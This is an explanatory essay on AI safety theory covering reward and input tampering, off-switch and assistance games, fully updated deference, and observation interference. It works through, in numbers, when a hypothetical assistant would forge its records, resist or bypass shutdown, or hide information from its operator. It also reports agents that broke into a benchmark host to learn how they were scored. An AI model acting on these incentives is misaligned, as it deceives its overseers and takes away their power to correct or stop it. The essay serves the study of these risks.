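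*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that such an agent would have to wait until it had a workable plan for taking over. The mere possibility of tampering later would give it a reason to deceive people and preserve itself now.

All this concerns extremely capable systems. In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen does not expect human-level AI to threaten humanity's existence, except by helping to create something more advanced.

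### The decision in numbers

Suppose the stockroom assistant is already sure that A is the right medicine. It gives the proximal model a probability of 0.1, and it can set up a script that delivers 100 lines for A to its own memory. Setting up the script would keep it from ordering five boxes of A. The assistant gains 100 if the proximal model is true and loses 5 if the distal model is true. The expected gain is 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the expected loss is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the assistant tampers, although it is 90% sure that the lines are worthless. If setting up the script kept it from ordering 20 boxes, the expected loss would be 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the assistant would not tamper.

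In general, with probability p on the proximal model, a gain of G if it is true and a loss of L if it is false, tampering pays when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L / (G + L)

The threshold is 4.8% when five boxes are at stake and 16.7% when 20 are.

| Probability of the proximal model | Gain if true | Loss if false | Expected gain | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
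| 10% | 100 | 5 | 10 | 4.5 | Tamper |
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 10 | 18 | Leave the log alone |
| 1% | 100 | 5 | 1 | 4.95 | Leave the log alone |
| 1% | 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 4.95 | Tamper |
| 1% | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Tamper |

A longer horizon increases the gain from tampering, because a secured machine keeps receiving lines. If the assistant loses no boxes by tampering, it tampers whenever its chance of getting away with it is above zero. People can lower the expected gain if they are able to stop the script. In the first row, the assistant tampers only if it has at least a 45% chance of getting away with it.

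Even when tampering isn't worthwhile, the assistant may want to find out which model is true. In the second row it leaves the log alone, for a value of 0. With a perfect test, it would tamper only if the proximal model were true, for an expected value of 0.1 × 100 = 10, so it would give up as many as ten boxes to run the test. If the proximal model had a probability of one in a thousand, the test would still be worth a tenth of a box.

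### Could an experiment settle the question?

A reinforcement learner can test whether its reward depends on the outcome or on the record by putting a piece of paper in front of the camera, because it sees the reward that follows. Cohen said the test would look slightly different when the evidence is human behaviour, but did not describe it. An assistant doesn't see a reward, so it can only make the outcome and the record differ and then watch what the person does.

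For example, the assistant could disconnect the log for a day, tell the clerk, and follow the orders through the stock count. If the clerk cares about boxes, the clerk still orders A with the usual probability of 0.88. If the clerk cares about lines, no order achieves anything, so the clerk picks A or B at random. Each order for A multiplies the odds of the distal model by 0.88/0.5, or about 1.76. Two such orders would lower the probability of the proximal model from 10% to about 3.5%, which is too low for tampering to be worthwhile when five boxes are at stake.

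This experiment will probably have the opposite result from the one with the camera. A reinforcement learner's reward passes through the camera, so the proximal model passes that test. Whether clerks type for the sake of a log depends on what the clerks want, not on the pharmacy's wiring, and real clerks want the medicine. A clerk who found forged lines would also complain. In an assistance game, that complaint is evidence about utility, whereas a reinforcement learner that has already settled on the proximal model would treat it only as a warning that people may switch it off.

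However, the assistant also reads the stock count from its own machine. Under a broader proximal model, the clerk ordered A to make that machine show the right stock count, and the day without a log is not evidence against this model. The assistant could also disconnect the stock scanner and ask the patients what they received, but their answers would reach it through a microphone or a keyboard.

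This regress has no end. In one proximal model, utility depends on what all the assistant's inputs, in the long run, indicate about patients and their medicine. If the assistant can tell from its inputs which of two actions the clerk took, this model can assign them the same values as the distal model does, and so predict the same choice. If the assistant can't tell, it learns nothing from the choice. Either way, the likelihood ratio is 1. Staging a temporary deception doesn't help, because the assistant can learn from the clerk's reaction only if something later reveals the truth, and then its inputs no longer give the false impression.

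*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by the Alignment Research Center, studies a similar gap in systems that predict what a camera will show. Some futures look great on camera but are catastrophic in reality. The system may have information that someone has tampered with the camera, even though the picture never shows the tampering.

But the model that survives every test is much odder than the one about lines in a log. It requires the clerk to care more about giving the assistant a lasting impression that patients got their medicine than about whether they got it. Suppose that, of the original 10%, the simple model about log lines had 8 percentage points and the odd one had 2. Once experiments have eliminated the simple model, the odd one has a probability of 2/92, or about 2.2%. An assistant that could gain 100 or lose 5 would now leave the log alone. One that could gain 1,000 would still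 tamper, but it would have to forge the log, the stock count and everything else it might ever see, which is far harder than adding lines to a file.

Cohen's essay argues that if an agent gives both models some weight and cannot test them, it is rational to maximise the average of their utilities, weighted by the models' probabilities. If both utilities lie between 0 and 1, neither can dominate the average, and a capable enough agent may be able to nearly maximise both. In the magic box example, it would put a 1 in front of the camera and protect it, and also improve the world so that the box itself showed a high number. A stockroom assistant with the same uncertainty would keep patients supplied and also forge its inputs. The patients would be fine unless the two projects needed the same resources.

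### Is the proximal model too strange to matter?

Most people would dismiss the idea that a clerk types for the sake of a log. Cohen partly accepts that an assistant might dismiss it too.

The essay defends the assumption that advanced agents in general won't rule out the proximal model. Developers will probably give these agents ready-made models of the real world, so a hypothesis about cameras and computers would be easy to add. And an agent dogmatic enough to reject, without evidence, a hypothesis people would find reasonable would probably reject other reasonable hypotheses too and be less competent as a result.

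The point about dogmatism is convincing for the camera but less so for the clerk. Any engineer would agree that the reward might depend on what the camera sees, but people don't find it reasonable to think that clerks type for the sake of a log. A ready-made model of the world could support either side of the argument, since it would also contain a lot about why people go to work.

Cohen was not certain about the assumption either. The essay gives a 25% chance that it fails for at least 35% of the very advanced agents whose developers aren't trying to avoid the problem, and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90% of them. Cohen deliberately made these figures optimistic, and they cover all kinds of advanced agent, not just those that learn from human actions. The chance of failure should be higher for an assistance game. But the decision table shows that tampering can be worthwhile even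 when the assistant gives the proximal model a low probability, if the gain is large or the assistant loses almost nothing by tampering.

### Do trained systems pursue the signal they learn from?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objects to a different part of the argument. In a post called *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that training may select systems for the reward they get without making them want reward. One of Cohen's interviewers compared this to dog breeding. Someone who always breeds from the dog that is best at a task will end up with dogs that are good at it, but none of the dogs needs to know or care about the breeding.

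Cohen answered that a system which has to learn what counts as success while it acts must treat some of its observations as evidence about its goal. These could be the score on the screen in an unfamiliar video game, or a user typing "perfect, that's great" to a chat assistant. Each such observation has a physical form, and the system may be able to interfere with it.

Cohen responds to two apparent counterexamples from human behavior. The first is that evolution selected us for having descendants, yet most of us don't try to have as many as possible. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and responds only to what actually happens, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training program with a model of the world, however, can test a policy in situations that have not happened yet. The second is that people learn by reinforcement but don't spend their lives chasing dopamine.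 Cohen replies that people are born with many of their goals, so they are poor evidence about systems that learn only from reward.

Cohen's reply shows that a competent assistant has to look for evidence of what people want, but not that it will value the evidence more than what people want. An assistant that cares only about the medicine can still study the log closely, and it will want the log to be accurate. Cohen accepts something like this for a chess program, but would say that an enormous built-in bias makes the program believe reward comes from winning, where others would say that it just wants to win.

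The dispute therefore depends on which biases training produces, which theory alone can't settle. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have done so mainly to learn how a benchmark scored them, so some trained systems do look for the source of a score. But these agents were not trying to infer anyone's wishes from that person's behaviour.

### Ruling out the proximal model

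Cohen encourages researchers to design agents that break at least one of the assumptions. According to the essay, several popular safeguards break none of them. Richer feedback, such as telling a system which of two actions is better, still arrives in some physical form. If a person has to approve every action, the system must find actions that look innocent, but a plan to gain power would need those anyway.

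The most direct remedy is to give the proximal model no weight, which breaks assumption 3. The stockroom's designer could include in Θ only parameters under which utility comes from boxes on the shelf, and no evidence could then give the proximal model any weight. But the designer would also have to supply the model of the world. If the assistant learns its own model from data, that model has no variable labelled "shelf" that the designer could use to define Θ.

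*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a related setup for reinforcement learning, in which the true utility depends on the state of the world and a separate function describes how tampering distorts the signal the agent receives about that utility. But the state of the world includes the state of the agent's machine, so someone still has to decide which utility functions to allow.

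A designer who can't exclude proximal models might make them more complicated, for instance with the button Cohen discussed. If the two models would otherwise be equally likely and each extra bit halves a model's probability, about 4.3 extra bits would deter an assistant that could gain 100 or lose 5 by tampering. Each doubling of the gain would require one more bit.

*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal from a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, takes another route. *Finding Goals in the World Model* describes a system that locates the person inside its own learned model of the world:

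1. The system trains its world model only to predict observations.
2. One program searches the world model for agents, and another picks out the operator, the person whom the system should serve. Together they estimate the operator's policy.
3. A further program works out which utility functions would explain that policy.
4. The system searches for actions whose predicted results score well by those utility functions.

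The third step uses roughly this formula:

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well as the operator's, judged by U)

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of the utility function U. A utility function gets a high probability if it is simple and few random policies would score as well on it as the operator's policy does.

This could help because a policy includes what the person would do in situations that never happened. If the world model predicts that clerks would order the right medicine even with no log, a utility function that counts lines explains their behavior badly, since a random policy would score just as well. The assistant gets the result of the experiment without disconnecting anything. But it has to rely on its world model for what clerks would do without a log, and two world models can fit all the data and still make different predictions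 about that.

The researchers had built only a very small example. They did not know, even in principle, how to identify all the programs running inside a neural network. The program that picks out the operator would also have to reject chess programs, thermometers and evolution, which the formula might rate as more intelligent than a person.

### Changing how the assistant plans

A pessimistic assistant can still hold the proximal model, but it violates assumption 2 because it doesn't weigh gains against losses by their probabilities. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that chooses the policy with the best worst case over a set of world models. In the stockroom, tampering is worth 100 under the proximal model and −5 under the distal one, so its worst case is −5. Leaving the log alone is worth 0 under both. A pessimistic assistant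 therefore leaves the log alone as long as the distal model stays in the set, however likely the proximal model is.

If tampering doesn't reduce the number of boxes, both choices have a worst case of 0. To break the tie, some plausible model must imply that tampering does harm. In *safety cases for pessimism*, Cohen proposes to create such a model through training data in which tampering is always punished. The most likely explanation of the data may be that only unsuccessful tampering is punished, but a pessimistic agent plans for the possibility that all tampering is.

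Too much pessimism would stop an agent from acting, so Cohen's designs include a mentor, such as a person, who takes over when every option looks bad. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies this design. The agent's rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. When its estimate of future reward falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

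Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. They also prove that, if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

the agent's own planning never triggers the event E until a mentor has done so. Here K(E) is the length of the shortest program that can recognise the event, and C is a constant. If a fairly short program can recognise "the agent has seized control of its input" and no mentor ever does this, the agent won't either.

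No computer can run the agent exactly as defined. It also avoids beneficial new actions along with harmful ones, and it might build a successor without the same restraint. Using it in an assistance game is also difficult because the agent becomes cautious by observing high rewards, and an assistant doesn't observe rewards.

A short horizon makes assumption 4 less likely to hold, because an experiment takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. It also reduces the gain from tampering. Suppose the script delivers one line an hour for 100 hours, and the assistant gives up five boxes immediately to set it up. An assistant that looks four hours ahead expects to gain 0.4 and lose 4.5, and tampering brings a net gain only if the horizon is longer than 45 hours. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world for the next hour's reward, but warns that such an agent might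 break the clock that ends the hour.

Cohen has also proposed shutting the agent and its operator in a sealed room. The agent can only display text, it cares only about reward received before the operator leaves, and the session ends early if information might leak out. This is meant to make assumption 5 false by leaving the agent no way to gain control of anything outside the room. The agent could still manipulate the operator, but it would have no reason to influence what the operator does after leaving.

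MONA is a training method with short horizons. David Lindner said on AXRP in 2025 that it aims to prevent multi-step plans, such as tampering now to get more reward later. Within a single step, an agent can still have a reason to win approval by bad means.

The argument doesn't apply to imitators, because an imitator predicts what a person would do and doesn't plan to maximise anything. A program that copies the clerk won't forge lines if clerks don't, but it also won't find better ways to keep patients supplied. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, answer six arguments that advanced imitators could cause human extinction.

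A compromise is to imitate a person at their best. A quantiliser acts as a person would, given that the result must be among, say, the best 10% of what that person would usually achieve. Cohen thinks even narrowing this to the best one in a trillion might be safe if the imitation were perfect. But a sensible predictor gives a small probability to anything it can't rule out. If it gives a bizarre plan a one-in-a-million chance, a one-in-a-trillion quantiliser could choose that plan.

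*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that a similar problem arises for reinforcement learners that have to stay close to an imitator, and gives evidence from a language model that it may matter in practice. In the interview, Cohen suggested using an imitator that gives probability only to actions it is confident a person would take, and asks for a demonstration when it is unsure.

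These remedies make systems less useful, which gives developers a reason to avoid them. In the abstract for a March 2026 talk, *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen wrote that pessimism, imitation and short horizons all appear to unavoidably reduce capability, and that preventing a race to the bottom would therefore require international coordination.

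## Would an assistant let itself be switched off?

People can stop an assistant that forges its records, or does anything else they dislike, as long as they can switch it off. But as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires a system to let itself be switched off, to avoid causing its own shutdown, and to do its job well when nobody wants it to stop. Without the last two requirements, a system could shut down at every opportunity, which would be safe but useless.

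### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed that uncertainty about the goal can give an assistant a reason to keep its off switch working. Their game is a small assistance game about a single action, which is worth U to the person. The person knows U, and the assistant has only probabilities for it. The assistant moves first and has three choices:

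- It can act at once without consulting the person, for a utility of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a utility of 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, for a utility of U, or switches it off, for a utility of 0.

A rational person allows the action if U is positive and switches the assistant off if U is negative. Waiting therefore brings the larger of U and 0, which is never less than U and never less than 0. Averaging over everything U might be gives

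E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the two things the assistant can do alone. If the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

Suppose the stockroom assistant is considering an order for ten boxes of A and thinks there is a 60% chance that patients need A. The order is worth 10 if they do and −10 if they don't, so ordering at once has an expected utility of 6 − 4 = 2. If the assistant waits, the clerk allows the order when it is worth 10 and switches the assistant off when it is worth −10, so waiting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The difference of 4 is the expected loss that the clerk prevents. If the assistant is 99% sure that patients need A, waiting is still better, but only by 0.1.

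This works because the clerk's decision depends on U, so the assistant can learn about U from it. If lightning switched the assistant off half the time, whatever the order was worth, waiting would be worth only half of 2, or 1. The assistant therefore has a reason to protect itself from lightning but not from the clerk.

### When the person makes mistakes

If the clerk gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth

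0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. Above that, the assistant does better by ordering without asking. If it were 90% sure about A, it would stop asking once e went above 0.1. So in this example, the assistant defers only while the clerk is less likely than it is to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it is sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

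People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as in the Boltzmann formula. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly when an assistant should defer to such a person, if its beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With β as the person's rationality, the assistant waits if

|μ| ≤ βσ² / 2

Suppose β is 1 and the assistant expects the action to be worth 2. If σ is 4, the right side is 8, so the assistant waits. If σ is 2 it is indifferent, and if σ is 1 it acts without asking. So an assistant that keeps learning about U without changing its best estimate will eventually stop deferring to anyone who sometimes makes mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the assistant's choice depends on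 only five statistics.

A designer could make the assistant more uncertain than the evidence justifies. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, because it made worse use of what it knew about its customer. The loss of usefulness was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The result also depends on the game lasting one round and on there being no penalty for asking questions. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) considers a game of 100 rounds in which the person responds to the robot's first proposal by telling it to shut down. The robot learns that this proposal was bad, but it has 99 rounds left and may have a better idea. So instead of shutting down, it does nothing for the rest of the round and makes another proposal in the next. Freedman and Gleave fix this by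 letting the person answer "wait", which rejects the proposal without shutting the robot down. The robot can then infer from an order to shut down that it has nothing better to offer.

If asking a question reduces utility, the assistant asks only when the answer is worth more than that loss. The stockroom assistant would accept a loss of up to 4 when it is 60% sure about A, but only 0.1 when it is 99% sure. Freedman and Gleave point out that nobody would want a household robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug. But a robot that doesn't always ask will do some things without giving anyone a chance to stop it.

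### When the assistant has a faulty goal

The most important reason to have an off switch is that the designers may have made a mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that some mistakes also remove the assistant's reason to obey the switch.

In Carey's example, a system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 to half of the people it might serve and −50 to the other half. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, and the system calculates the −50 as +54. A faulty system always prefers the risky action, because it calculates the value as either 2 or 54. In 5% of cases, this causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases bring at most 2 each, so the average is negative whatever people tell the system to do.

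Carey then adds a shutdown button, which the person can press after the system has chosen the risky action but before any harm is done:

| Design | What happens | Best average utility |
|---|---|---|
| The system decides whether to obey the button | A faulty system ignores it | Negative |
| The system must obey the button | The person asks for the safe action and shuts down any system that disobeys | 0.9 |
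| It must obey, but can avoid the place where the button works | A faulty system takes the detour | Negative |
| It must obey, and gets a large reward for shutting down | Working and faulty systems both shut down | 0 |
| It must obey, and shutting down is worth as much to it as carrying on | A faulty system takes the detour if it gains even slightly by doing so | 0.9 or negative |

This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that waiting is best according to the assistant's own beliefs. The faulty system is unsure how good the risky action is but certain that it is better than shutting down, so it expects to gain nothing by waiting for the person's judgment.

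Carey notes that a wrong prior could easily cause the same problem. Suppose the stockroom assistant's prior rules out medicine B, and it knows that the clerk errs 10% of the time. It values ordering A at 10 and waiting at 9, and would treat any attempt to switch it off as one of the clerk's mistakes. Checking the assistant's predictions of human behavior may not catch such errors. A system that can't distinguish two human actions can appear to predict people perfectly and still always choose the worse one.

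Carey concludes that a shutdown button shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being free of errors. A small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, should be able to override everything else, and the system should have a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks this could probably be done within the CIRL framework but does not show how.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the assistant can learn about U only by letting the person decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the assistant had another source of information, it might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Suppose the clerk errs 10% of the time, so waiting has an expected utility of 5. If the assistant could find out which medicine patients need by reading the doctors' notes, it would order A only when A was right, for an expected utility of 6. It would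 then prefer to keep itself running until it had read the notes.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. An assistant may defer because people know something about its goal that it doesn't. But it can usually do better by learning what they know and then pursuing the goal itself. Once it has learned everything it can, it has "fully updated" and no longer has a reason to defer. If it foresees this, it already has a reason to resist shutdown.

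Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with a system that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer reaches for the off switch. The system infers that blue paperclips are wrong and that the other two options are equally likely. If it guesses, or makes half of each, it can expect 50% of the best achievable result. Shutting down is better if people would achieve 70% on their own. But the system could also refuse to shut down, ask what people want, and then achieve close to 100%.

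Making the assistant believe that it can't learn any more from people doesn't solve the problem, because the assistant would then have no reason to let them decide. It defers to people only if it expects their choices to reflect the true goal, in which case it can learn from those choices.

Rohin Shah replies that an assistant that refuses to shut down may be doing what it should. If a toddler in a rage wishes its parents were dead, parents who cared only about the toddler's interests would not kill themselves. The assistant's refusal is harmful only if it has learned the wrong goal, and a correctly specified assistant would take great care to avoid learning the wrong one. If it had a billion years ahead of it, it would be worth spending a thousand of them to learn a single fact that had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the resulting utility.

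But Shah also says nobody knows how to specify such an assistant correctly. It needs the right set of possible utility functions and the right model of how human behaviour reveals them. A small error in either might be catastrophic, though Shah isn't sure it would be, since there is plenty of evidence that people don't want to be murdered. Shah does agree that an assistant nobody can switch off leaves less room for error.

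In an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagreed about how likely such an error is. Russell argued that a system could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He added that if the system's final goal gave people 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they would still probably be far better off than without its help. Yudkowsky answered that the system doesn't have to be certain, because it will stop learning when more evidence isn't worth gathering. With any learning rule that anyone can currently write down, he expects its best estimate by then to be far from what people value. He accepted that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than a full description of them, but argued that a system with a slightly wrong rule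 would not let anyone correct it.

An assistant's uncertainty therefore protects people while it is still learning, but not against an error that its own learning can't correct.

### When the assistant knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Each player sees only part of the situation, and the solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected utility. Even though the person is still perfectly rational, the assistant's best policy may be to bypass the off switch.

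In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has some code for the job, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

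| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to answer without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. On version 1.0, running the code has an average utility of −1, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, the average is 2, so the person agrees. The expected utility is therefore 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the expected utility is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the highest of any pair of policies.

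Legacy code does little harm on the wrong computer, so the assistant can safely run it without permission. If it asked, a person with version 1.0 would refuse in case the code was modern, and would lose the payoff of 3. With the better policy, the person also learns something from whether the assistant asks, because the person knows it asks only about modern code.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without losing utility. If instead the assistant knows everything relevant that the person knows, it never needs to ask. Even so, telling the person more can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, when the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks. When the person can see the whole number, the best policy is for the assistant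 to ask about only one of its two types of code. Expected utility rises from 1 to 4/3, so the person is better off but has less control.

### Why more communication can reduce deference

If the assistant could tell the person which code it has, the person would run it only on the right computer, for an expected utility of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The assistant could then always defer. But being able to share only part of what it knows can make the assistant defer less.

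The table below adapts an example from the full version of Garber and colleagues' paper. In the original example, the policy that defers less only ties with one that always defers, so one payoff here is slightly higher to break the tie. The assistant knows whether the code is X, Y or Z, the person knows which of four computers will run it, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| | Code X | Code Y | Code Z |
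|---|---|---|---|
| Computer 1 | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Computer 2 | −20 | +10 | −2 |
| Computer 3 | −20 | −20 | +3 |
| Computer 4 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

If the assistant can't send messages, its best policy is to ask every time. The person agrees only on computer 4, and the expected utility is 60/12 = 5.

Now suppose the assistant can send one of two messages, such as a red or a green light. If it shows red for X, shows green for Y, and runs Z without asking, its expected utility is 79/12, or about 6.6. This is slightly better than asking every time, with red for X and green for Y or Z, which gives 78/12 = 6.5. Confusing X with Y loses a lot of utility, while running Z on the wrong computer loses only 2, so it is best to use the two messages for X and Y. With a third light, the assistant could identify all three codes and would ask every time again, for an expected utility of about 6.9. The assistant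 therefore defers less with two messages than with one or three.

In all these examples, the assistant bypasses the person for the person's own benefit, as Shah's reply would suggest. Garber and colleagues still see a reason to worry, because the utility function in a model may leave out some of what people care about, perhaps including their wish to stay in control. They also don't know how often such situations arise in practice.

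Agrawal and colleagues prove that assistants that would each defer when acting alone will also defer as a group if the value of their joint actions is the sum of the values of their separate actions. Otherwise, the group may not defer, even though each assistant would defer alone.

### Building deference in

Another approach is to give the system deference as a separate goal, so that it doesn't have to follow from uncertainty. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five separate utility functions in strict order of priority:

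1. Defer to people.
2. Keep the off switch accessible.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid large side effects.
5. Do the task.

The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss of deference. Nayebi proves that a system with these priorities defers in the single-round version of Garber and colleagues' game, and extends the guarantees to multi-step games.

In the file-deletion example, such a system would ask about legacy code too, which would reduce the expected utility from 1.75 to 1 if the system couldn't tell the person which code it had. The designers also have to define the higher priorities correctly. Nayebi, for example, defines a working off switch as one where, if the assistant waits and the person chooses "off", the system ends up in one of a specified set of "off" states. If that set wrongly included a state in which a copy of the system was still running elsewhere,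 the system could satisfy the definition without really being off.

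## Would an assistant hide information from the person it helps?

Garber and colleagues found that an assistant with private knowledge may do best by making a decision itself instead of leaving it to the person. It could also let the person decide but change what they see. This can't happen in the standard assistance game, where both players see the whole state of the world. But someone who asks an assistant to search the web usually reads a summary of pages they never open, and the assistant chooses what the summary includes.

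### A game in which each player sees only part of the world

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied a version of the game with this feature. The players still share a utility function whose parameter θ only the person knows. The definition adds a set of possible observations for each player and a rule for what they see:

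O(oᴴ, oᴬ | s′, aᴴ, aᴬ)

This is the probability that the person observes oᴴ and the assistant observes oᴬ after the two have acted and the world has moved to state s′. It depends on the assistant's action, so the assistant can affect what the person sees. Each player's policy can depend only on that player's own observations and past actions. Both players now have private information about the world, so the shortcut that made CIRL easier to solve no longer works, and finding the optimal pair of policies is as hard as it is in team games generally.

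An action is observation-interfering if some other action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate utility, but gives the person strictly more information. One signal is at least as informative as another if someone could produce the second from the first, perhaps by rolling dice, without knowing the state. An exact stock count is more informative than the message "more than ten boxes", because the clerk can work out the message from the count but not the reverse. If the assistant could show either one at no cost, showing the message would be interference. Leaving out a report to avoid delaying an order would not be interference.

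Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can account for the interference. The person becomes less certain about the world, but their beliefs stay calibrated, so things they consider 70% likely happen 70% of the time.

Often the assistant has no reason to interfere. In one example, it tries to install a program on a machine where logging is switched off, and succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the program is there and −2 if it isn't, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected utility of −0.5, so the person does nothing. If the assistant switches logging on first, the person runs the experiment only after a success, and the expected utility is 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore switches logging on, even though the log will show when it has failed.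 Emmons and colleagues prove that if the person observes everything the assistant observes, at least one optimal pair of policies has no interfering actions.

### Hiding things in order to tell the person something

When the assistant does have private information, hiding things may be its only way to share that information. Suppose a person has listed the available versions of CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. The assistant knows which versions work with the other software on the machine. It can't send messages, but it can remove versions from the list. Installing a version that works is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0.

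If all ten versions are available and three of them work, a person who sees the full list succeeds 30% of the time. If the assistant removes the other seven, any choice succeeds. Removing them counts as interference, because anyone with the full list could make the shorter one by crossing out seven lines. In every optimal pair of policies for this game, the assistant interferes this way. The person can pick anything on the list and get the best result without knowing what the assistant is doing. But they will wrongly believe that the missing versions are unavailable, which could matter if they rely on that belief later.

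This incentive persists even if the person plays optimally. It disappears if the assistant can send the person everything it knows, because the assistant can then show the full list and say which versions work. But the proof assumes that sending messages takes no time or effort and that the person understands them. Emmons and colleagues doubt that either assumption will always hold, even for assistants that can write text.

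Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives an example in which a robot doesn't warn its operator of a hazard. A warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is broken and the stack will fall, for an expected loss of 840. The operator can't see this. She thinks there is a 30% chance of danger, and a safe grab is worth 430, so letting the robot proceed looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 to her. The robot can ask for a review, which loses 100, but it can't explain why it is asking. If she treats the request as routine, she will approve the grab anyway, so the robot doesn't ask and the stack falls. If she understood that the robot asks only when it has seen a hazard, she would stop it, and the loss would be only 100. Over repeated rounds, she may learn what a request means, or learn about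 the hazards from the accidents.

### How this fits with the value of information

A classic theorem of decision theory states that free information never hurts a single decision-maker, on average. For evidence e and actions a,

Σ P(e) maxₐ E[U(a) | e] ≥ maxₐ E[U(a)]

The left side is the value of seeing the evidence before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing without it. The inequality holds because a decision-maker who sees the evidence can always ignore it and do as well as someone who never saw it.

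The CUDA example is consistent with this. The person does better with the shorter list because the assistant's choice of what to remove conveys what it knows. A person with the full list could not produce the shorter one, because they don't know which lines to cross out. If the assistant knew nothing the person didn't, the person could cross out the lines themselves. Emmons and colleagues use roughly this argument to prove that such an assistant never needs to interfere.

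Their second definition compares whole policies instead of single actions. If the assistant always removes exactly the versions that don't work, and the person knows this, the person can tell which available versions work from the short list but not from the full one, so the policy doesn't interfere under this definition. Every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies without interference in this sense, so the classic theorem still holds for a team that shares a goal. Garber and colleagues report a similar result for their off-switch games, where better information never lowers the best expected utility.

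It is essential here that all the players share a goal. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes games with an attacker, in which an informed AI lowers the expected utility of the defender it is trying to help. The AI would do better to commit to silence in advance, but nobody would believe that commitment, because once the AI knows the facts it has a reason to disclose them.

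The classic theorem also assumes that the decision-maker always makes the best use of the evidence. When the person does not, the assistant has two further incentives to interfere.

### Hiding things to find out what the person wants

In another example, a person chooses between two computers on a shared cluster. Both are built for ordinary processors (CPUs), one from Intel and one from AMD. The person cares slightly about the brand and much more about whether a machine is built for CPUs or for graphics chips (GPUs). The assistant knows neither preference, and it will later have to choose between a CPU machine and a GPU machine for the person. Getting the right brand now is worth 1 to the person, and getting the right type later is worth 10.

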